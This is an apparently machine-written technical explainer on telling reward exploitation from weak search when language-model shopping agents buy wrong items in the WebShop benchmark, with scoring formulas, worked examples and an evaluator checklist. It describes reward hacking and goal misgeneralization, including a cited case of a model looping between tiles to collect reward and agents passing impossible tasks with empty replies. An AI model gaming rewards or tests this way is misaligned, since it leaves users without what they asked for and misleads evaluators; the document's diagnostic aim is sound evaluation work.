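# Telling reward exploitation from poor search when language-model shopping agents buy the wrong product

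## The shopping task and the possible explanations of a bad purchase

A language-model shopping agent is a program in which a large language model reads an online shop's pages as text and chooses what to search for, click and buy. Researchers often test these agents in simulated shops, where purchases use no real money and a program can score them immediately. The agents frequently buy the wrong item, sometimes after looking at only one product.

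An apparently bad purchase has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have learned that a rough match earns a decent score for very little work. It may be bad at searching or at telling one product from another. The layout of the shop may have biased it towards the item it bought. Or the purchase may have been fine and the scoring program wrong. These explanations can look identical from the outside, but they need different remedies. For example, training the agent to search better would not fix a faulty scoring program.

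### One episode in WebShop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a widely used test shop, at Princeton University from 1.18 million products they scraped from amazon.com. The products fall into five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food.

An episode is one attempt at one instruction. One sample instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The agent starts on the search page, where it can only type a query. On every other page, it can only click one of the buttons shown. The query leads to a results page, which lists the 50 best matches, ten at a time. Clicking a title opens the item page, which shows the price and the options, such as size or colour, that a buyer selects before buying. From there the agent can open an item-detail page to read the description or the overview, and then go back.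 The Buy button is on the item page, and clicking it ends the episode. The shop has no basket and doesn't accept returns. The episode's trajectory is the recorded sequence of pages and actions.

The search engine matches words and always returns the same list for the same query. When Yao and colleagues used whole instructions as search queries, the described product appeared on the first page about a third of the time and was missing from the 50 results more than half the time.

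Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote each instruction for a particular product. The researchers showed them the product's title, category, descriptive tags and buying options, and asked for a request that would let a smart assistant find it. The request had to mention at least one tag and at least one option, without relying too heavily on the title. This produced 12,087 instructions of about 16 words each, and each has a price limit somewhat above the product's real price. Every instruction therefore has at least one right answer in the catalogue, the target product, though other products may also satisfy it and earn the same reward.

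The agent doesn't know which product is the target. It also can't see the attributes, which are short phrases that the researchers extracted from the product texts and attached to each item for scoring. In the sneaker example, the remark about rain stands for the hidden attribute "waterproof", and the puffy soles stand for "soft sole". The agent can't see the reward either. This is a number between 0 and 1 that the shop computes at purchase from the match in product type, attributes, options and price, with credit for partial matches.

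Work on WebShop commonly reports a task score, which is the average reward over episodes times 100, and a success rate, which is the share of episodes that earn the full reward of 1. The best-scoring agent that Yao and colleagues trained reached a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%, while expert human shoppers reached 82.1 and 59.6%. Full-reward purchases contributed 28.7 points to the agent's task score. The other 33.7 points, more than half of the score, came from purchases that were wrong in some respect under the benchmark's scoring.

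### Search, open, buy

Yao and colleagues print two of that agent's episodes beside a person's attempt at the same instruction.

The first instruction is to buy white blackout shades that measure 66 by 66 inches and are easy to install. The person searched, opened a product, went back, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened a different product, selected the size and colour, and bought it. This took 8 actions and earned a reward of 1.0. The agent searched once, with a query that, as printed, gives the width as 65 inches, then opened one product and bought it without selecting any option. This took 3 actions and earned 0.2. The second instruction is to buy a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 inches square, in a pattern named "gingko light". The person looked through several products and returned to the first one, taking 17 actions and earning 1.0. The agent again searched, opened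 a product and bought it, earning 0.25.

Yao and colleagues built this agent from two pretrained language models smaller than what we now call large language models, using BART to write queries and BERT to choose clicks. They trained it on 1,012 human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes those that earn reward more likely. The second stage made the agent less inclined to explore, which raises the suspicion that it had learned to collect partial credit with little effort.

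But the same three moves also appear without such learning. *ReAct* (2022), a paper on prompting language models to write short pieces of reasoning between actions, includes a trajectory by a model that had no WebShop training, only an example in its prompt. The task was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. With a prompt that showed actions but no reasoning, the model searched once, opened the first result, a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps at 85 dollars, and bought it without selecting a flavour. It scored 0.125. With the reasoning prompt, it noted that the first result was the wrong flavour, opened the third, selected apple cinnamon and the pack of 16, and scored 1.0.

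Yao and colleagues wrote a baseline program that pastes the instruction into the search bar and buys the first result without selecting any options. It gets a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%. Some of their human shoppers were nearly as quick. One bought a lamp in four actions, after a single search, and received a reward of 0.33. The researchers attributed this to impatience, which seems fair, but they had also told the workers that the score would not affect their pay of 70 cents per completed episode.

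The pattern also appears in later models. *Hierarchical Prompting Assists Large Language Model on Web Navigation* (2023) contrasts its method with an agent that hurriedly buys window coverings in the wrong colour, and treats the haste as a weakness of the prompting. In *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024), a trained agent buys the first item on the first page and earns a reward of 0.6667. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a shopping benchmark, names an error type for agents that buy without confirming important product details. None of these observations establishes why the agent stopped searching.

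### Proxy-seeking and incompetence

A trajectory can't show whether the agent was pursuing the reward. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built an order-checking task in which an agent could inflate its own completion score. Kezendirane labelled every episode by replaying it, but conceded that such labels "cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion". The useful definitions therefore describe what an agent would do if conditions changed and leave out its intentions.

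A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for what the user wants. In WebShop the proxy is the reward. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in how the reward is defined or computed, without doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal footing. Write P(a) for the average proxy reward that a way of acting a collects, and T(a) for the average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of acting, a and b, such that

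P(a) > P(b) while T(a) < T(b).

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 to 0), even though it achieves less of what the owner wanted (1 to 2).

As a shopping example with invented numbers, suppose the user can use only the exact product described. One agent buys a near match every time and earns 0.6 per episode. Another buys the right product in half its episodes and something worth 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. The proxy ranks the first agent higher, though its user never gets a usable product. Partial credit is therefore hackable for such a user, but this doesn't show that any particular agent exploited it.

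Proxy-seeking is behaviour that persists because it raises the proxy, even though the agent could serve the user better. Incompetence is failure because the agent cannot search, read, compare or select well enough, regardless of the reward. If the shop stops giving credit for near matches and the agent has a chance to learn this, a proxy-seeking agent should start comparing products and selecting options, since it was already able to, while an incompetent agent should keep buying products in the wrong shade.

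Reward exploitation doesn't easily explain a hasty purchase, because in WebShop the right product with the right options earns 1.0, more than any near match. An agent that maximised reward perfectly would therefore buy the right shades, unless longer browsing reduced the value of the reward. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ, usually set a little below 1, can do this by shrinking a reward for every extra step it takes to reach. For the pillow cover, the agent can get 0.25 after 3 actions or 1.0 after 17, so the hasty purchase is the better choice only if γ to the power 14 is less than 0.25, which requires γ below about 0.91. For the shades, with 0.2 after 3 actions or 1.0 after 8, γ would have to be below about 0.72. Practitioners commonly set γ near 0.99, so discounting alone is a poor explanation of haste in an agent that could reliably do what the person did.

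If an agent often selects the wrong size even after browsing, then browsing earns it much less than 1.0 on average, and a quick purchase may be the best it can do. Weak skill and a generous reward can therefore combine to make the agent buy too quickly. Under the definitions above, this counts as incompetence as long as the agent really could do no better, but fixing it might require both stricter scoring and better skills.

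### Wrong goal or failed capability

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) draws a similar distinction for agents in video games and grid puzzles. The researchers trained one agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. The paper uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. If the agent had died on an obstacle or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability.

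The goals "move right" and "move towards the tall wall at the end" both fit the behaviour, so the researchers ran further experiments to tell them apart. Attributing a goal to a shopping agent that buys the first result requires the same care, because "buy the first result", "buy as soon as possible" and "buy whatever shares the most words with the instruction" will often lead to the same purchase.

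Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Their main example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly and accumulated negative reward. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" it.

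Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a quick adjustment, such as a new prompt or a little fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. The model in the banana-chip episode meets that standard, because a different style of prompt led it to the right purchase. Over 500 test instructions, *ReAct* reports success rates of 30.1% with the actions-only prompt and 40.0% with the reasoning prompt. A wrong purchase by a capable model therefore doesn't by itself show proxy-seeking, since the prompt may have failed to bring out the ability. An evaluator should test the model and its prompt together.

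In the coin and sphere experiments, which showed goal misgeneralization, the agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward, whereas reward hacking exploits a flawed reward, and WebShop's reward may be flawed. Both can happen to a shopping agent. If its training shop usually lists the right product first, it may learn to buy whatever comes first and keep doing so in a shop with a worse search engine, even if the scoring has no flaw. The method used in the games also applies to shopping agents, which can be tested by changing the conditions until a wrong goal and a missing skill lead to different behaviour.

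The distinction matters in practice because the remedy for one fault can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead. A better model of its surroundings helps if the agent was merely incompetent, but if its reward model is biased, the agent may plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Extra search training could likewise make a shopping agent that chases partial credit better at getting that credit with the wrong product.

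### Two explanations outside the agent

Proxy-seeking and incompetence are both faults in the agent, but the shop may be responsible instead. The banana-chip buyer and the trained agent in *ReAct Meets ActRe* both took the first item on the list, which is about as consistent with the item's position steering them as with laziness.

The purchase may also be better than its score. When Yao and colleagues re-scored 100 expert trajectories by hand, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9, because the scoring program relies on exact matches and misses synonyms. An evaluator who treats every score below 1 as a bad purchase will look for causes of failure in some purchases that were good.

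The four explanations make different predictions, which follow from the definitions and not from any single published experiment:

| Explanation | Near matches stop earning credit, and the agent learns the new rule | Someone supplies a good query or a shortlist | Same products in a different arrangement | People re-score the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-seeking | It compares more and selects options | Little change | Little change | Still bad |
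| Incompetence | Little change | Better purchases | Little change, or erratic | Still bad |
| Steering by the shop | Little change | Depends on the order of the shortlist | It buys a different item | Still bad |
| Mis-scoring | Lower scores for acceptable purchases | Little change | Little change | Acceptable after all |

Real agents will show a mixture of these patterns. The column on near matches is also easy to misread. An agent whose training has finished won't react to a new scoring rule until someone retrains it or tells it about the rule, so unchanged behavior in that column isn't evidence for any of the explanations.

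### How the reward could reach the agent

Proxy-seeking is possible only if the reward can affect the agent's behaviour. WebShop gives its reward once, after the purchase, when the agent has no decisions left to make. A model that has never trained on the task, and whose prompt doesn't mention grading, cannot be responding directly to that reward. The model that bought the strawberry crisps could not have known that the purchase would score 0.125. If such an agent exploits the scoring, the cause must be its training, its prompt, or a guess about how someone will grade it.

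The most obvious way for an agent to learn about the scoring is through training, which leaves no trace in the prompt. The WebShop prompt in *RewardFlow* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, contains the task, the current page and the permitted actions, but does not mention reward. An agent with this prompt must have learned anything it knows about the scoring from earlier episodes.

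Other prompts give the agent more detailed instructions. The one in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) explains that the reward depends on how well the product, the selected options and the price match what the shopper needs, and it warns that options the agent doesn't click are not part of the purchase. If an agent skips the options after reading that, ignorance of the rule can't be the explanation. The prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) also tells the agent to choose a size or colour before buying, but adds that it needn't check the description or attributes. An agent that never opens a detail page under those instructions is following them, but an evaluator who reads only the click log would mark it down for rushing.

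Guessing is harder to identify. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small grid puzzles with prompts that left out the objective and the reward structure. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two tiles to collect reward instead of completing laps. That looks like exploitation without any training on the task. The result applies only partly to WebShop, because the race gives rewards during the episode, and Çağatan and Zhao describe the visible reward as something the agent perceives. A shopping agent that gets one score at the end has no rewards to follow while it shops.

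A fair share of the bad behaviour seems to have come from not knowing what the task was, rather than from gaming. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective was to complete laps, its score on the hidden measure of real progress rose from −9.06 to 21.96. That one instruction closed more than half of the gap to a sibling model, which scored 48.42 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao still conclude that an unclear task is not the main cause of the failure. Misunderstanding also improved a score in one case. The sibling model did well on a test of whether agents accept interruption because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect.

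An agent's training history is therefore part of the evidence in WebShop. Calling an agent "untrained" is a claim about that history, which an outsider usually can't check for a commercial model. Çağatan and Zhao left their puzzles unexplained partly because descriptions of well-known test environments may already be in a model's training data. WebShop has been public since 2022, along with its reward formula and a list of tips for scoring well.

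## Checking what the reward pays for

An evaluator can test the scoring program more easily than any other part of the shop, because recomputing a score takes only a record of what the agent bought. The program may give a low score to a purchase the user would have been happy with, or a high score to one the user would have returned.

### The reward formula

When the agent clicks Buy, WebShop compares the product with the requirements behind the instruction. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

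reward = type coefficient × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) / (attributes asked + options asked + 1)

The price point is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The type coefficient lies between 0 and 1 and cuts the reward when the agent buys the wrong type of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. Without the coefficient, an agent could buy one instead of the other and lose no reward.

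The fraction gives every requirement the same weight. Shoes in a size the user can't wear lose as much reward as shoes that lack the attribute "easy to use". A purchase of the right type that misses one requirement out of n earns (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 with three requirements, 0.75 with four and 0.83 with six. The penalty for each miss therefore shrinks as the user adds requirements.

### The type rule

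The type coefficient depends partly on how many nouns the purchased product's title shares with the target's. The rule in Yao and colleagues' appendix also checks whether the two products are in the same broad category, out of five, and whether they have the same detailed category on Amazon. *ShopSimulator* describes a somewhat different rule and presents it as following WebShop's implementation.

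| Type coefficient | Yao and colleagues, as printed | *ShopSimulator* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Every other case | Same initial search query, or at least two shared levels in the category path, or title overlap above 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Title overlap above 0.2, and both categories match | None of those three conditions holds |
| 0.1 | Title overlap below 0.1 | Title overlap below 0.1 |
| 0 | No title overlap | No title overlap |

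The 0.5 line in the printed rule is almost certainly a mistake. Under that rule, an agent that bought the target product with every option correct would earn only 0.5, because the product matches its own title and both of its categories. Yet expert shoppers earned the full reward in 59.6% of episodes. *ShopSimulator*'s version makes more sense, but an evaluator should read the code that produced the scores.

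Even the sensible version of the rule is crude, and can count a face cream as the right type of product when the target is an eye mask. Amazon lists the eye mask under "Beauty & Personal Care", then "Skin Care", then two narrower levels. A face cream filed under "Skin Care" shares the first two levels, which is enough for a coefficient of 1.0 as long as the titles have some nouns in common.

The reward can also be too harsh. Yao and colleagues print an episode in which a person was asked to buy a "lead free bracelet birthday cake jar candle" under 50 dollars, bought a birthday candle in a round tin, and earned 0.03. Meeting one requirement in three would normally earn 0.33, so the score probably includes a type coefficient of 0.1, even though the person bought the wrong variant of a candle rather than a different kind of product.

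### When buying now earns more than searching

Partial credit can make it worthwhile to stop early. In the following example the formula is WebShop's and the success rates are invented. An instruction asks for two attributes and one option and sets a price limit. The agent has the right product open. If it clicks Buy without selecting the option, it gets the default variant and earns

(2 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

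The agent could instead carry on, trying to work out which variant the user means and checking other listings. Suppose this completes the task 70% of the time, and the other 30% of the time the agent runs out of steps without buying anything. Carrying on then earns an average reward of 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70.

Over many such episodes, an agent that always buys at once has a task score of 75 and a success rate of 0%, because it never buys exactly what the user asked for. An agent that always carries on has a task score of 70 and a success rate of 70%. Training on the reward would push an agent towards buying at once, and the agent that does so would rank above the other on a leaderboard sorted by task score.

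The example assumes that the default variant doesn't count as the requested option, that the type coefficient is 1, and that later rewards aren't discounted. It also assumes that unsuccessful searches end with no purchase, which does happen with weak agents. *ShopSimulator* allows 30 actions in its single-turn setting, where the user states the whole request at the start. Without further training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed to settle on a product in about 39% of those episodes.

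More generally, let b be the reward for buying now, p the chance that carrying on completes the task, and f the average reward when it doesn't. Buying now earns more only if

b > p + (1 − p) × f.

Modest changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Buy now | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Carrying on completes the task 80% of the time | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Unsuccessful searches end in a purchase worth 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
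| Unsuccessful searches end with the agent buying the default variant after all | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| The instruction asks for two options, and the agent selects neither if it buys now | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Only a full match earns anything | 0 | 0.70 |

The fourth row matters most in practice. An agent that remembers the product it found, and returns to buy it before its steps run out, loses no reward by looking further. So under this formula, an agent has a reason to buy at once only if it can't manage its remaining steps or can't find its way back. To address this, *ShopSimulator* tells the agent in its prompt to buy the most suitable product before it reaches the step limit.

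The calculation also doesn't explain haste when the missing option is plainly labelled on the page. Selecting it takes one click, p is close to 1, and the full reward is higher than 0.75. If an agent still skips the option, the evaluator needs another explanation, such as a habit from training or a failure to notice the buttons.

Unlike WebShop, some environments also reward speed. In MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks, the original scoring multiplies any positive reward by the share of time remaining, according to Farama's documentation page *Reward*. If a shopping environment did the same, a near match worth 0.75, bought after a tenth of the time, would earn 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, while a perfect purchase after four tenths of the time would earn 0.6. Even an agent that never failed would then score higher by buying the near match. *Ecom-RLVE*, a training environment for e-commerce assistants,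 includes an efficiency bonus for finishing quickly, and an evaluator would have to compare its size with the penalty for a missed requirement. MiniWoB users can switch off the time penalty or the partial rewards to see how much of a score depends on them.

*ShopSimulator* also scores purchases with a stricter reward, which multiplies the shares of matched attributes and matched options instead of adding up the matches. The default variant in the example scores 0 under this reward because its option share is 0. On the same set of single-turn purchases, GPT-5 averaged 63.9 on the WebShop-style reward and 44.8 on the strict one, and fully succeeded in 40.8% of episodes. The WebShop-style average alone would make the agent seem much closer to reliable than it was.

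### The score of a shopper with no skill

The baseline program buys the first search result without comparing products, but its purchases still have about two thirds of the requested attributes because the search engine has already matched the words. Only 9.6% of its purchases earn the full reward, so 36 of its 45.6 points come from partial credit.

A task score of 50 out of 100 is only 4.4 points above the score of the first-result program, so that program is a more useful baseline than zero. The best-scoring agent that Yao and colleagues trained scored 62.4, which covers 46% of the gap between the first-result program and the human experts, who scored 82.1. Measured by success rate, the agent covers 38% of the gap.

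The floor set by this program depends on the shop. When Yao and colleagues ran the same program on the real Amazon site, on 100 instructions that they scored by hand, its task score was 45.8, close to the published 45.6, but its success rate was 19%. On eBay, its task score was 31.7 and its success rate was 7%. Yao and colleagues attribute the Amazon results to Amazon's better search engine. An evaluator who changes the catalogue or the search engine should therefore run the program again rather than rely on the published score.

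The program never selects an option, so its occasional full rewards should come only from instructions that don't require one. Products in the catalogue have an average of 0.67 options, so many have none. For those products, buying the first result without clicking anything else can be good shopping. An evaluator should separate instructions that require options from those that don't before treating a missing option click as a symptom.

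### Good purchases that score badly

Yao and colleagues re-scored 100 purchases by average workers and 100 by experts by hand. The scorers kept the formula and relaxed only the matching. They accepted a product described as "easy carry" when the hidden attribute was "lightweight", but refused blue when the shopper could have selected cyan. To avoid bias, they finished scoring before looking at the automatic results.

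The average workers' score rose by 1.4 points, from 74.9 to 76.3, while the experts' rose by 8.4. All of the experts' gain came from attributes and options, since their price and type scores were already perfect. Two groups are too few to establish a trend, but the gap suggests the scoring program may underrate careful shoppers more than careless ones. If that also holds for language-model agents, the program will understate the difference between a good agent and a mediocre one.

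No purchase lost points in the manual scoring. This is weak reassurance, because the changes that Yao and colleagues describe could add credit but gave scorers little reason to remove any. The manual scoring also kept the same weights. A wrong size still counted as only one missed requirement out of several, so agreement between the two scores can't show that shoes that don't fit deserve 0.75.

Part of the problem is how the shop got its attributes. Yao and colleagues extracted two-word phrases that were statistically distinctive of each product category, reviewed the top 200 per category, and discarded those that made no sense, such as "oz ml", or were too vague, such as "hair color". This left 670 attributes, about three per product. A cream listed as "for dryness" may therefore lack the attribute "dry skin", while the same cream listed in different words has it. The reward also ignores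 pictures, so the right colour adds nothing to the reward if it appears only in the photograph.

In 2022, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, from the same group, revised the scoring in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*. They replaced exact matching with a program that recognises synonyms and similar words. On the expert purchases, the automatic score rose from 81.5 to 87.7, closing about three quarters of the gap to the human scorers' 89.9.

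Yang's (2023) master's thesis, *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, gives a fuller account of the original program and the new one. The original gave no credit for "light weight" when the attribute was "lightweight", and it ignored the word "organic" in a product's title if the instruction treated it as an option. The new program searches all of the product's text. With it, the experts' attribute score rose from 78.1 to 85.2 and their option score from 56.1 to 64.9. It still fails to match "three" with "3" and can't distinguish "blue" the colour from "blue" the mood. The thesis gives the average workers' original score as 72.4 in one table and 74.9 in another, so the size of their improvement is uncertain.

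Yang found that the revised program scored none of the 200 purchases higher than the human scorers did. But people made those purchases without being trained to exploit the new matching rules. A program that searches a whole description for a word might give credit for "waterproof" when the text reads "not waterproof". Reinforcement learning could lead an agent to exploit such an error even if the error didn't show up in 200 ordinary shopping trips.

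More than two versions of the matching rules may be in use. The rules in *ShopSimulator* are supposed to follow WebShop's implementation. They match attributes and options approximately and look for missing attributes in the title and description, which is closer to the revised program than to the exact matching that Yao and colleagues describe. Two papers that report a "WebShop score" may have used different matching rules, and a difference of a few points between them may come from the scoring.

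### Full reward for a different product

Other products can satisfy an instruction as well as the target does, so an evaluator who counts only purchases of the target as correct will undercount successes. *ShopSimulator* avoids this by having annotators check that no other similar product fully satisfies each instruction.

The more worrying case is a product that meets every scored requirement but not the request. Workers who wrote the instructions ticked the attributes they had mentioned, and the program scores the ticked ones. If a worker mentioned a feature but forgot to tick it, a product without that feature can still earn 1. Attributes such as "easy to use" are so general that matching them proves little. Yao and colleagues also warn that some options are so specific that they identify the product. A search for "d17(dedicated right, back)" may lead straight to the target, letting the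 agent ignore the rest of the instruction. The purchase is then right, but the high score is poor evidence that the agent can compare products.

### Lessons from audits of other benchmarks

Scoring faults of this kind are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. The checklist distinguishes outcome validity, which means that a passing score indicates success, from task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with outcome validity, seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

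Their best-known example comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. WebShop doesn't have this flaw, because an agent that never buys gets no reward. The closest equivalent is the first-result program, whose partial credit is harder to notice than a false pass.

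Loose matching can also inflate scores. Zhu and colleagues estimate that problems with string matching overstate agents' performance on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, by 5.2%. In WebShop's hand check, matching errors made scores too low instead. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way matching errors shift scores, and making a matching rule more generous, as the 2022 revision did, may turn underestimates into overestimates.

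An evaluator can follow one of the checklist's recommendations using only results they already have. If agents consistently fail tasks that look easy, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. Another recommendation is to use an environment that doesn't change after release. WebShop meets this one because its catalogue and search engine are fixed, but a test on a live shopping site doesn't.

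Benchmark builders have begun to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes the scores, so the agent under test never runs its own evaluation. An auditing agent reads each trajectory for signs of gaming, and the researchers compared its judgements with people's. A WebShop agent can only search and click, so it cannot alter its own score, but reading trajectories would still help expose purchases that satisfy the scoring but not the request.

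### Checks before blaming the agent

The list below adapts the checklist to WebShop and adds the calculations above. Only the first-result program and the manual re-scoring come from published shopping experiments.

1. Buy a few target products with the right options and confirm that each earns 1.0. Then leave out one option and confirm that the reward falls by the expected fraction. WebShop's closing page shows the purchased product's options, attributes and category beside the target's, so these checks take minutes. Record which type rule and which matching rule the code uses.
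2. Run the first-result program on the same instructions and in the same shop as the agent. Add a program that buys a random result from the first page. Report the agent's distance above the better of the two.
3. For each instruction, calculate what the right product earns in its default variant. Compare this with the agent's measured chance of completing the task if it carries on, including what it earns when it fails. Mark the instructions on which buying early earns more.
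4. Look for anything that pays for speed, such as a discount factor, a time penalty or a bonus for short episodes. Find out what happens when the agent reaches the step limit.
5. Give people about 100 purchases that scored below 1, without the scores, and ask whether the user would keep each product. Suppose the agent's success rate is 30% and the reviewers accept 20 of the 100. The corrected success rate is then 30% + 0.20 × 70% = 44%, with a sampling range of roughly 39% to 50%.
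6. Do the same with a sample of purchases that scored 1, and subtract those that the reviewers reject.
7. Read the instructions that every agent fails, starting with the ones that look easy. Remove any that no product in the catalogue can satisfy.
8. Report the task score and the success rate together, separately for instructions with and without options.

If the fifth check overturns many of the failures, the evaluator should correct the scoring program and rescore the existing logs before testing the agent further. The old trajectories remain valid for an agent that never trained on the reward, because WebShop reveals the score only after the last action. But an agent that trained on the faulty scores may have learned from the faults, and rescoring its purchases won't undo that.

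## Measuring progress, clicks and purchases from the log

Even when an evaluator trusts the scores, two agents can get the same task score by failing at different steps. One may never see a product that would satisfy the user, while the other opens the right product but buys it in the wrong size. The log records every page and click, so the evaluator can find where each agent went wrong without running new episodes.

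### Four stages of a successful purchase

To turn a raw WebShop log into stages, the evaluator also needs the hidden requirements that the scoring program uses. A short program can then calculate the reward for buying any product with its best options. A product is suitable if buying it this way would give the full reward.

An episode can then pass up to four stages:

1. **Shown.** A suitable product appeared on a results page that the agent opened.
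2. **Opened.** The agent opened the item page of a suitable product.
3. **Options selected.** At some moment the agent had a suitable product open with the requested options selected, so that clicking Buy would have earned 1.
4. **Bought at full reward.** The agent clicked Buy at such a moment.

The first stage should count any suitable product, not just the target. Yao and colleagues found that searching for the whole instruction usually misses the target. Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra (2024), in *ChatShop*, ran the same kind of search but looked for any product that could earn the full reward, ignoring options. They found one among the 50 results 86.8% of the time. An evaluator who looks only for the target would therefore blame the search for many failures that happened later.

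Only the results pages the agent opened should count, and some agents aren't allowed past the first. In *HIPLAN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompt their WebShop agent to find something suitable on the first page and forbid it to click Next. An agent that follows this prompt won't see a perfect product ranked fourteenth.

The third stage is defined by the reward that clicking Buy would have earned, which handles two awkward cases. If the instruction asks for no options, the agent passes this stage as soon as it opens a suitable product. If the scoring program gives credit for an option named in the product's title, the agent passes without clicking that option.

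Each stage rate is the share of episodes reaching that stage that go on to pass it. The other measures have different denominators, so an evaluator should always print each measure's denominator.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Shown rate | Episodes with a suitable product shown | All episodes |
| Opened rate | Episodes with a suitable product opened | Episodes with one shown |
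| Option rate | Episodes with the requested options selected | Episodes with a suitable product opened |
| Completion rate | Episodes that earn the full reward | Episodes with the options selected |
| Purchase rate | Episodes that end with a purchase | All episodes |
| Unfinished rate | Episodes that end without one | All episodes |
| Step of purchase | Median number of actions, including the click on Buy | Episodes that end with a purchase |
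| Products opened | Average number of different item pages | All episodes |
| Searches made | Average number of queries, with repeats listed separately | All episodes |

Multiplying the four stage rates gives the success rate, so every lost episode belongs to exactly one stage.

The step at which the agent buys is the easiest of these measures to misread, because buying as early as the fifth step is a sign of a problem only if the agent skipped something along the way. Li and colleagues divided 77 successful expert demonstrations on WebShop into an average of five milestones each, with 1.11 actions per milestone, so a successful expert needed only five or six actions. Their method had the highest success rate of those they tested, and it also shortened the agent's WebShop episodes by 37% on average compared with the others.

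### Checkpoints in a test shop

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) uses a small shop built for this kind of diagnosis. Every button, link and text field on the site writes a line to a log when an agent uses it. The page addresses serve as checkpoints. The address of the results page contains the search terms, and the address of the checkout page contains the product and its customisations, so a program can determine how far the agent got. For each checkpoint, Li and Waldo specified "golden logs", the entries that a correct run would leave. Comparing these with the agent's own entries identifies the action that failed.

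Two agents, natbot (a simple text-based program from 2022) and SeeAct (which also uses screenshots), each attempted two tasks eight times. The first task was to order a MacBook Pro to a given address. SeeAct never succeeded and natbot succeeded once, so on success rate alone they look about equally bad. But natbot found the laptop and put it in the cart all eight times, then got the shipping form wrong seven times. SeeAct searched correctly all eight times but never opened the product. In the second task, adding a laptop with the best customisations to the cart, SeeAct completed the search in five of eight attempts and opened the product in none of those five.

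Li and Waldo could tell from the log where SeeAct was failing, but they had to watch the agent to discover that it was clicking the box around the link instead of the link itself. In a WebShop log, an agent with a similar fault could look as if it had seen a suitable product and chosen not to pursue it.

They also found that one mistake can produce many failed entries in the log. An agent that abandons a form after the first field appears to have failed at typing several times, so they allowed a checkpoint to count the form as a single action. Similarly, if a WebShop agent buys immediately and misses three requested options, an evaluator should record one early purchase rather than three failures to read a button.

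### Two agents with the same task score

The figures in this example are invented. Two agents attempt the same 200 instructions, all of which ask for at least one option.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable product shown | 160 (80% of 200) | 80 (40% of 200) |
| Suitable product opened | 120 (75% of 160) | 70 (88% of 80) |
| Requested options selected | 40 (33% of 120) | 56 (80% of 70) |
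| Bought at full reward | 36 (90% of 40) | 50 (89% of 56) |
| All purchases | 200 | 180 |
| Average reward of the other purchases | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Success rate | 18% | 25% |
| Task score | 63.9 | 64.0 |

The task scores come from

A: (36 × 1 + 164 × 0.56) / 200 = 0.639

B: (50 × 1 + 130 × 0.60 + 20 × 0) / 200 = 0.640

where the last term for B covers the 20 episodes in which it bought nothing.

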